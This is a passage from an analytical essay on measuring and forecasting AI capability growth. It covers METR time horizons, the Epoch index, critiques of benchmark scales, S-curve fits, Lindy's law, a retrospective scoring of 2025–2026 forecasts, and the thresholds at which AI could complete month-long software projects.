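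*Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues, 2026) tested a much wider range of work. The study collected answers from 41 language models to more than 6,000 tasks involving text, taken from the US government's catalogue of occupations. People with experience of each job rated the answers. An answer counted as a success if a manager would probably accept it without edits.

A tenfold increase in the time a task takes a human reduced the log-odds of success by only 0.27, or 0.08 per doubling. That slope is about a seventh of the slope on METR's tasks and well below METR's cutoff. In about half of the job families, Mertens and colleagues found no statistically significant relationship between human time and success.

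When β is this small, slight changes in α or β greatly change the horizon, h = 2^(α/β). Raising the success rate from 60 to 66 percent would multiply the horizon by ten. Mertens and colleagues report that success rates rose by 8 to 10 percentage points a year, while the length of task that models could complete at a given success rate doubled every 2.7 months. Both figures describe the same progress, but doubling at that rate amounts to 22-fold growth in a year. If β were zero, the horizon would not exist, because success would not depend on task length.

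The slope may be steeper than Mertens and colleagues found. The people who rated the answers also reported how long the tasks take, and errors in their reports would make the measured slope flatter. The researchers also kept only tasks that a language model judged suitable for AI help, which may also have flattened it. But it is hard to attribute a sevenfold difference to these causes alone. For much office work, the success rate is a more stable measure than the time horizon, and it is closer to what an employer needs to know.

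*BRIDGE* (2026) describes a method for predicting how long tasks take people without timing them on every new benchmark. The method estimates each task's difficulty from AI results and converts it into a human time. This could save a great deal of work in programming, where AI difficulty and human time are closely related, but Mertens and colleagues' results suggest the conversion would be unreliable for many other jobs.

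### Is there a good axis for capability?

Some critics argue that better data won't solve the problem, because capability has no good vertical axis. Saying that AI is speeding up, or that one model was a bigger advance than another, requires a scale on which equal steps mean equal improvements. Lizka (2026), in *AI benchmarking has a Y-axis problem*, objects to drawing conclusions from the slope of benchmark scores because most of them have no natural unit.

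In the fullest version of the argument, every measure's score must be proportional to what the test measures, which must in turn be proportional to what people care about. A learner who answers 40 questions correctly on a driving theory test is probably a better driver than one who answers 20, but not twice as good. When scores aren't proportional to skill, they usually still rank people correctly, but they don't show how much better one person is than another.

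The Epoch index passes the first test only if the same S-curve describes every benchmark. If harder benchmarks have differently shaped curves, equal steps on the index don't represent equal gains in capability. The data are too sparse to determine the shapes. Elo ratings avoid this problem in chess, where being good at the game is nearly the same as winning. But a system that outscores another on 99.9 percent of programming tests isn't necessarily a thousand times as good at programming.

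Time horizons have a real unit, so critics attack them on the second test. The time people need for a task may rise exponentially with its difficulty. If it does, an AI system that improves in equal steps will double its horizon at each step, and the exponential growth will reflect how people slow down on hard tasks. Taking the minutes literally also has strange consequences. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 had a 50 percent horizon of 293 minutes, and its successor, Opus 4.6, had a horizon of 719 minutes. If capability were proportional to the horizon, that single update would have been a larger advance than all progress in AI up to Opus 4.5.

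Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found faster progress since 2024 in its index, in the logarithm of METR's time horizons and in a set of mathematics tests. The change coincided with reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. The critics suspect that all three measures share a distortion, in which case their agreement may not confirm the acceleration. Newer, harder tests often require many correct steps in a row, so the gap in scores between good systems and slightly better ones may be larger than on older tests. Steady progress would then appear to speed up as systems moved from the old tests to the new.

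A fourth measure, based on a single machine-learning benchmark called WeirdML, showed no acceleration, as the critics would expect. Epoch AI's alternative explanation is that WeirdML allows only five attempts and no outside tools, whereas companies have recently trained their systems for different conditions. WeirdML also had only about a year of data from before reasoning models, too little to detect a change reliably. A better test would recalculate the index using only benchmarks older than the systems it scores. If the acceleration disappeared, the critics' explanation would look much stronger.

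A measure can be useful without being proportional to capability, and this is the best reply to the general argument. Employers pay for work by the hour, so a manager may care directly whether AI can do an eight-hour job. A forecast that it will do so by a certain date can be right or wrong regardless of what "capability" means. Physicists also used thermometers before they had a theory of temperature, even though mercury and alcohol expand slightly differently. But they could check their thermometers against the freezing and boiling points of water, and AI researchers have few such fixed points.

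The critics seem right that no current measure can show how many times more capable one system is than another. Their argument is much weaker against forecasts of a specific quantity. *AI benchmarking has a Y-axis problem* suggests tracking specific milestones and data on use and economic effects, and comparing samples of different systems' work side by side. This evidence takes longer to collect, but it lets readers judge for themselves what an improvement is worth.

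### "Three times more capable each year"

This argument rules out claims like the one by O'Neill and colleagues that AI systems are "becoming over three times more capable each year" and will be over 1,000 times as capable within six years. They derive this from METR's seven-month doubling time, and their arithmetic is correct, since a year contains 12/7 doublings and 2^(12/7) is about 3.3.

The length of software tasks that a system completes at a fixed success rate triples in a year. The table shows the same year of progress on other measures, for a system that starts with GPT-5's score on the Epoch index. The table uses METR's slope of 0.6 and Ho and colleagues' conversion formula.

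| Measure | At the start | A year later | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% time horizon | 3 hours | 10 hours | 3.3 times as long |
| Success rate on a three-hour task | 50% | 74% | 1.5 times as high |
| Failure rate on a three-hour task | 50% | 26% | About half |
| Capability, with WinoGrande at zero | 2.65 | 2.97 | 12% higher |
| Published Epoch index | 150 | 158–159 | 5–6% higher |

O'Neill and colleagues give two conflicting measures of AI progress. They expect AI in 2030 to be 5,000 times as capable as GPT-4 and 200 times as capable as GPT-5, which makes GPT-5 25 times as capable as GPT-4. But they also cite a test of ten kinds of mental ability on which GPT-4 scored 27 percent and GPT-5 scored 57 percent, only about twice as high. Neither ratio measures how much more capable GPT-5 is, because a percentage on a mixed test is no better a unit of capability than a time horizon.

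METR cautions that the growth rate may not hold for real-world tasks, but the problem would remain even if the rate held everywhere. The data do support the narrower claim that, between 2019 and early 2025, the length of software tasks that the best AI systems could complete half the time grew about 3.4-fold a year.

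## How much do AI forecasts depend on the measure chosen?

Most measures of AI are rising quickly, but at very different rates. The table shows where six of them would be after three more years at their recent pace.

| Measure | Recent growth | After three more years |
|---|---|---|
| Computation used to train leading systems | Doubled every 5 to 6 months, 2010–2024 | 64 to 147 times as much |
| GPU performance per dollar | Doubled every 2.1 years, up to 2023 | 2.7 times as high |
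| Published Epoch index | About 18 points a year, 2024–2025 | 53 points higher |
| 50% time horizon | Doubles about every 3.6 months | About 1,000 times as long |
| 80% time horizon | Doubled about every 3 months, August 2025 to April 2026 | About 4,000 times as long |
| AI companies' revenue | Roughly tenfold a year, early 2026 | About 1,000 times as high |

The first two rows together imply that developers will have to spend 24 to 55 times as much on each leading system, because training computation would grow 64- to 147-fold while a dollar would buy only 2.7 times as much computation.

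The rate for the Epoch index comes from the scores of two models. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, released in June 2024, scores 130, and GPT-5, released in August 2025, scores 150. Another 53 points would be a large gain, but it can't be expressed as a multiple because the index's zero is arbitrary.

METR's latest report, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), puts the 50 percent horizon at up to 27 hours as of November 2026. A horizon a thousand times longer would be about 14 years of full-time work.

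The growth rate for the 80 percent horizon is the least certain. *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025), on LessWrong, gives GPT-5's 80 percent horizon as 25 minutes. The record reached three hours in April 2026, according to *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Benjamin Todd, 2026). METR changed its tasks between the two measurements, which may explain part of the rise. METR expects the horizons at different success rates to follow similar trends, but they can diverge for a while. GPT-5's 50 percent horizon was about 5.5 times its 80 percent horizon, while METR's first estimates for Claude Opus 4.6 were 14.5 hours at 50 percent and 63 minutes at 80 percent, a 14-fold gap.

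Revenue is the one measure in the table with an obvious limit. Todd puts the combined annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic at $100 billion in July 2026. If it grew tenfold a year, it would reach $100 trillion, roughly the output of the world economy, in mid-2029. If it tripled each year, it would get there in 2032. Revenue growth must therefore slow within a few years, however the technology develops.

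### Why METR's doubling time halved

In 2025 METR reported that the 50 percent horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019, and may have doubled every four months in 2024. METR (2026) expanded the set of tasks from 170 to 228 in Time Horizon 1.1, released that January. The estimated doubling time then depended on both the tasks included and the period measured.

| Systems released | Doubling time, old tasks | Doubling time, new tasks |
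|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days | 196 days |
| Since 2023 | 165 days | 131 days |
| Since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days |

METR did not retest GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5, so the new figure in the first row reuses their old estimates.

With the old tasks, moving the starting point from 2019 to 2024 raises the growth rate k from 1.29 to 2.32 a year. Switching to the new tasks raises it further, to 2.84. About two thirds of the total increase therefore comes from the later starting point and one third from the change of tasks, although the two versions also cover slightly different sets of systems.

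The effect of the tasks is easiest to see in two systems that METR tested on both the old and new tasks. On the old tasks, the horizon grew from 5.4 minutes for the first GPT-4 to 289 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5, doubling every 172 days. On the new tasks, it grew from 3.5 to 320 minutes, doubling every 151 days. METR thinks the new tasks have a slightly different mix of difficulty because it expanded the set without strict rules for what to include.

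Errors in the human task times affect the trend much less than the horizons themselves. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, recalculated the horizons while allowing for failed human attempts and for uncertainty about how long each task takes. The doubling time changed by at most 10 percent. A consistent error as large as the typical difference between people would shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3. The analysis could not test whether METR had assigned stronger people to the harder tasks, which could distort the doubling time too.

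By early 2026 METR was also running out of tasks that the best systems could not do. It estimated Opus 4.6's time horizon at about 12 hours, with a 95 percent range of 5.3 to 66 hours. Of the 31 tasks in Time Horizon 1.1 that take people eight hours or more, METR had timed people on only five and estimated the times for the rest. In May it warned on its results page, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

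For the November report, Kinniment and colleagues added much longer tasks and found a doubling time of about 3.6 months. That is about 110 days, which falls between the 131 days METR had reported in January for systems since 2023 and the 89 days for systems since 2024. Most of the drop from the earlier doubling time of seven months was therefore visible before 2026 began. In mid-2026, Poleg's *The Task Horizon* gave METR's fitted doubling time as 188 days overall and 129 days since 2023, almost the same as in January.

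Joining figures from different sets of tasks can make progress appear to slow. A rise from 12 hours in February to 27 in November would imply a doubling time of about eight months. The most likely explanation is that the same system gets a lower horizon on the new tasks, so the two figures do not belong on the same trend line.

Estimates for short periods also change as new systems arrive. In August 2025, *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (ryan_greenblatt, 2025) put the doubling time at 185 days for 2024 and 135 days for 2025. A few months later, METR estimated 109 days for the whole period since 2024 on the same tasks.

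### Epoch AI's test for acceleration

A steeper line through recent points may be a coincidence, so Epoch AI based its finding of faster progress on how well different curves predicted later results. It compared eight curves, from a straight line to a hyperbola that becomes infinite on a particular date, on each of its four measures. It fitted each curve to the results up to a cutoff, compared the curve's predictions with later results, then moved the cutoff forward by one result and repeated. It ranked the curves mainly by their errors over the six months after each cutoff.

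For three of the measures, the best predictor was a pair of straight lines, one for reasoning models and one for the rest. The line for reasoning models started higher and rose two to three times as fast. On WeirdML, a single straight line did best. Epoch AI reached the same conclusions when it repeated the test with different selections of models, partly to check that companies weren't creating the appearance of faster progress just by releasing models more often.

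The test is better at showing that progress sped up than at predicting what comes next. Several other curves that bend upwards, including a hyperbola, did about as well as the pair of lines. With two lines, the horizon keeps doubling at a constant, faster pace, while on the hyperbola the doubling time shrinks towards zero, so their forecasts for 2030 would be very different. The pair of lines also benefits from hindsight, because when Epoch AI chose the curves, it already knew that reasoning models had been a turning point.

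The three measures that sped up also mostly cover mathematics and programming. Computers can check answers in these fields automatically, which makes it easier for companies to train AI systems by reinforcement learning, a method that rewards successful attempts. Epoch AI warns that progress may not have sped up as much on work that is harder to check.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) gives a central estimate that Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled in speed. According to *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026), the comparison uses the Epoch index and the period from March 2024 to October 2025, and the plausible range is 1.3 to 3 times the earlier speed. The comparison assumes that equal steps on the index are equal gains in capability, which *General capability* (Lewis, 2026) disputes. Anthropic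 redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, so outsiders cannot check the estimate.

### A sigmoid through METR's data

Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026), in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, argued in February 2026 that METR's data supported an S-curve at least as well as an exponential. They took the 15 systems that METR had labelled state of the art, ending with GPT-5.1 Codex Max in November 2025, and fitted

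horizon = γ / (1 + e^(−(δ₁ × release date + δ₂)))

where γ is the ceiling. The curve's inflection point, at which the horizon reaches half the ceiling, fell on 6 June 2025. The record at that time was about an hour and a half, which implies a ceiling of roughly three hours.

They also proposed a model with two parts, which multiply each other:

horizon = γ₁ × base × (1 + γ₂ × reasoning)

"Base" is the ability a system gets from its size and initial training data, and "reasoning" is the ability that later training in step-by-step thinking adds. Each follows its own S-curve. In the fitted model, base ability passed its inflection point in November 2024, and reasoning was forecast to pass its own in June 2026. The combined forecast stayed close to METR's exponential until July 2026 and then levelled off.

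| Curve | Mean squared error | Typical error in minutes |
|---|---|---|
| Single S-curve | 27 | 5 |
| Two parts, each an S-curve | 204 | 14 |
| METR's exponential | 340 | 18 |
| Two parts, each a flexible curve | 512 | 23 |
| Two parts, each exponential | 2,875 | 54 |

These scores favour the single S-curve for a reason unrelated to its shape. Ge and colleagues fitted it by minimising squared errors in minutes, while METR minimised errors in the logarithm of the horizon. A fit in minutes depends almost entirely on the last few systems. A 10 percent error on GPT-5.1's horizon of 173 minutes adds about 300 to the sum of squared errors, while a tenfold error on GPT-2's, predicting 20 seconds instead of 2, adds 0.09. Ge and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison is unfair, that their models have more parameters and that they tested every curve on the data used to fit it.

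The idea behind the two-part model is that capability is the product of several technologies, each on its own S-curve. Under this assumption, all of them grow exponentially early on, and their growth rates add up. As each one levels off, the total loses that technology's contribution to the growth rate, and growth stops once all of them have levelled off. Steady exponential growth therefore needs a supply of new technologies, and a chart of past growth cannot show whether the next one will arrive.

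Newer systems quickly overtook the forecast. METR had already measured Opus 4.5 at 289 minutes, above the single curve's ceiling, although that system was not in the data and its uncertainty range started at 110 minutes. Opus 4.6 came out in the same month as the paper, and even the low end of its range, 5.3 hours, was well above the ceiling. METR's original seven-month exponential trend, extended from GPT-5.1, would also have been too low, at about four hours, as was the two-part model, which had forecast nearly the same values for early 2026.

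Ge and colleagues had said they wanted to show how fragile forecasts of exponential growth were, rather than to make a rigorous forecast of their own. The new results are evidence against their dates and ceiling, but they don't rule out an S-curve with a higher ceiling. METR doesn't fit an S-curve because, before growth slows, tiny differences in the data lead to very different estimates of the ceiling.

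### A default for trends nobody understands

In his reply, Astral Codex Ten's *The Sigmoids Won't Save You*, Scott Alexander accepts that every exponential eventually levels off, but points out that forecasters tend to expect this to happen just as they make their forecasts. Official solar power forecasts, for example, predicted year after year that growth in installations was about to level off.

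For a trend whose causes are a complete mystery, Alexander suggests Lindy's law, the rule that a process will typically last about as long again as it has lasted already. In its simplest form, the chance that a trend of age a lasts at least s more years is

a / (a + s)

Alexander dates the current era of AI from 2019, so the trend's age, a, is 7 years, and the chance that it lasts at least two more is 7/9. That leaves a 22 percent chance that it ends sooner. Alexander calls seven more years the "average", but under this formula it is the median. The average is infinite, because the formula implies that a few trends last extremely long.

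The estimated chance that the trend will end within two years depends heavily on the start date chosen. It is 11 percent counting from 2010, when training computation was already growing, and 50 percent counting from 2024, when progress sped up.

Under Lindy's law, a trend has an even chance of lasting twice as long as it already has, so one that has lasted ten years has an even chance of reaching 20. Some older trends offer a rough test of this rule. The largest nuclear bombs grew for 16 years, processor clock speed for about 22, fusion's triple product for 26, hard disk storage per dollar for about 30, and accelerator energy and American railways for 60 each. Transistors per chip had been growing for 62 years by 2021.

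| Age of trend | Trends that reached it | Trends that lasted as long again |
|---|---|---|
| 10 years | 7 | 6 |
| 20 years | 6 | 3 |
| 40 years | 3 | 0, with transistors undecided |

This is consistent with the rule, but seven cases could hardly have contradicted it. These cases are also famous because they lasted, so judging by them makes young trends look more likely to last than they are.

In the transistor series, annual doubling stopped in about 1975, after 16 years, but growth stayed exponential, at a slower rate, for decades. Whether Lindy's law gave a good forecast in 1975 therefore depends on whether a change of pace counts as the end of a trend. Alexander describes the rule as predicting when a trend "changes shape", which would include speeding up. The rule is therefore a reason to doubt that AI progress is about to stop, but a poor reason to expect any particular doubling time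 to last.

Alexander also makes a fairer demand, that anyone who expects AI progress to stop soon should explain what will stop it. Ge and colleagues offer an explanation, which is that the gains from reasoning will run out. But their forecast also requires that no breakthrough of similar size arrives, and they leave it to others to assess whether one will.

### Scoring eighteen months of forecasts

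In October 2026, Todd compared forecasts from the previous 18 months with what happened. The public and superforecasters, who have the best record of predicting world events, underestimated AI progress the most. AI experts did better but still underestimated it, and company leaders were slightly too optimistic.

| Quantity | Forecast for the end of 2026 | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath score | 32% (Todd) | 40% at the end of 2025, 94% by September 2026 |
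| LiveCodeBench Pro score (programming contests) | 23% (Todd) | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| 80% time horizon | 3 hours (most forecasters) | Reached in April 2026 |
| Revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | $90 billion a year (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |

Measured as a ratio, the FrontierMath forecast was much worse than the revenue forecast, because the score reached 2.9 times the predicted value and revenue reached 1.1 times. But a score cannot exceed 100 percent, so it could never be more than 3.1 times the forecast of 32 percent. Revenue has no such cap, and the year had five months left. If revenue grows at a rate of threefold a year, it will end 2026 at about $158 billion, 1.8 times the forecast. If it grows at a rate of tenfold a year, it will reach about $260 billion, 2.9 times the forecast, which is the same ratio as the FrontierMath score.

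A fairer comparison is how early each forecast came true. FrontierMath scores passed 32 percent at least a year early, and revenue passed $90 billion at least five months early. By this measure the benchmark forecast was still worse, but by a smaller margin.

A bounded benchmark can also hide a forecasting error completely. Todd predicted that systems would score 97 percent on FrontierMath in 2030. If they score 98 percent that year, his forecast will look excellent, even though systems were more than three years ahead of his schedule when they reached 94 percent.

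Todd gives two main reasons for his mistakes. In early 2025, he couldn't tell whether the faster trend since 2024 would last, so he often forecast something halfway between that trend and the older one. He also misjudged how scores rise, and now treats a jump from 2 to 4 percent as equal to one from 10 to 20 percent. This is nearly right for low scores on an S-curve, but not for high ones.

Forecasters did worst on mathematical research. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median estimate for when AI would solve an open problem such as a Millennium Prize problem was about 2054. According to Todd, AI seems to have solved one in September 2026, and by October it had solved hundreds of other important open problems. He had given AI a 7 percent chance of solving such a problem by the end of 2027.

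Almost all forecasters underestimated growth in AI benchmark scores, time horizons and revenue, but most correctly predicted that AI would not yet have large effects on economic output or employment. The errors are not fully independent, because they all come from the same 18 months, when one unexpected acceleration affected nearly every benchmark.

Scoring a forecast early can also mislead. On 14 January 2026, Cotra predicted a 50 percent horizon of 24 hours by the end of the year, with 15 and 40 hours as her 20th and 80th percentiles. In March, after METR estimated about 12 hours for Opus 4.6, she wrote in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) that her forecasts already felt much too conservative. By November the best published figure was 27 hours, close to her original forecast, though on harder tasks than the ones she had in mind.

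### From a line to an outcome

Anyone who extends a trend line to forecast when AI will be able to do a particular job also has to say what value on the chart would be sufficient, show that an AI that reached it could do the job, and explain why growth should continue until then.

A month-long software project takes about 167 hours of work. For a company that hires contractors for self-contained projects and loses little by discarding failed attempts, a 50 percent horizon of 167 hours is a reasonable threshold for saying that AI can handle such a project.

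Another company wants AI to take over projects from engineers who know its software well. Kwa and colleagues found that contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as METR's own staff on some tasks, so a month of the engineers' work might take contractors at least 835 hours. This company also needs a 95 percent success rate, because mistakes would reach its customers. Given the slope of 0.6 on METR's earlier tasks, raising the success rate from 50 to 95 percent requires the horizon to double another 4.9 times, a 30-fold increase.

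| Threshold | 50% horizon needed | Date if it doubles every 3.6 months | Date if it doubles every 7 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| A month of contractors' work, 50% success | 167 hours | September 2027 | Mid-2028 |
| A month of experienced engineers' work, 50% success | 835 hours | May 2028 | October 2029 |
| A month of experienced engineers' work, 95% success | 25,000 hours | November 2029 | August 2032 |

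The dates are projected from 27 hours in November 2026. Both companies would say that AI can do a month-long project, but AI would reach their thresholds more than two years apart at the fast growth rate and more than four years apart at the slow one. Changing the growth rate moves the first company's date by only nine months.

All these dates assume that METR's measurements predict success on real projects. METR warns that an eight-hour horizon would not mean AI could do any eight-hour job, because METR's tasks are tidier than most work and AI performs worse when people judge its results as a whole than when automatic tests score them. METR's November report included tasks that require more judgment. In one, AI systems designed new AI tests for METR's researchers, who considered none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue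 on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). A company whose projects depend on such judgment might wait much longer than the table suggests.

Some forecasters define the threshold by outcome. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) forecasts the arrival of a "Superhuman AI Researcher", roughly the point at which a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI. People care about this outcome, but none of the charts plot it, so the forecast needs a model to connect it to the charted trends. After METR's assessment of Anthropic, all of the forecasters came to expect this point in 2027. The most bullish of them had previously given it an even chance of arriving before 2029. The change depends partly on METR's guess that AI caused about 80 percent of the recent acceleration.

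If that guess is right, it is a reason to expect growth to continue or speed up, because better AI systems would help build the next ones. Rising costs could slow it. At the rates in the first table, spending on the largest training runs has to double every six to eight months. Growing revenue can pay for that for a while, but not once revenue growth slows. Some of the recent gains may also have come from a rapid increase in reinforcement learning, which started as a small part of training budgets and can't grow faster than the total budget indefinitely. Anyone forecasting 2032 has to judge which of these effects will be stronger, though that may not be necessary for a 2027 forecast.
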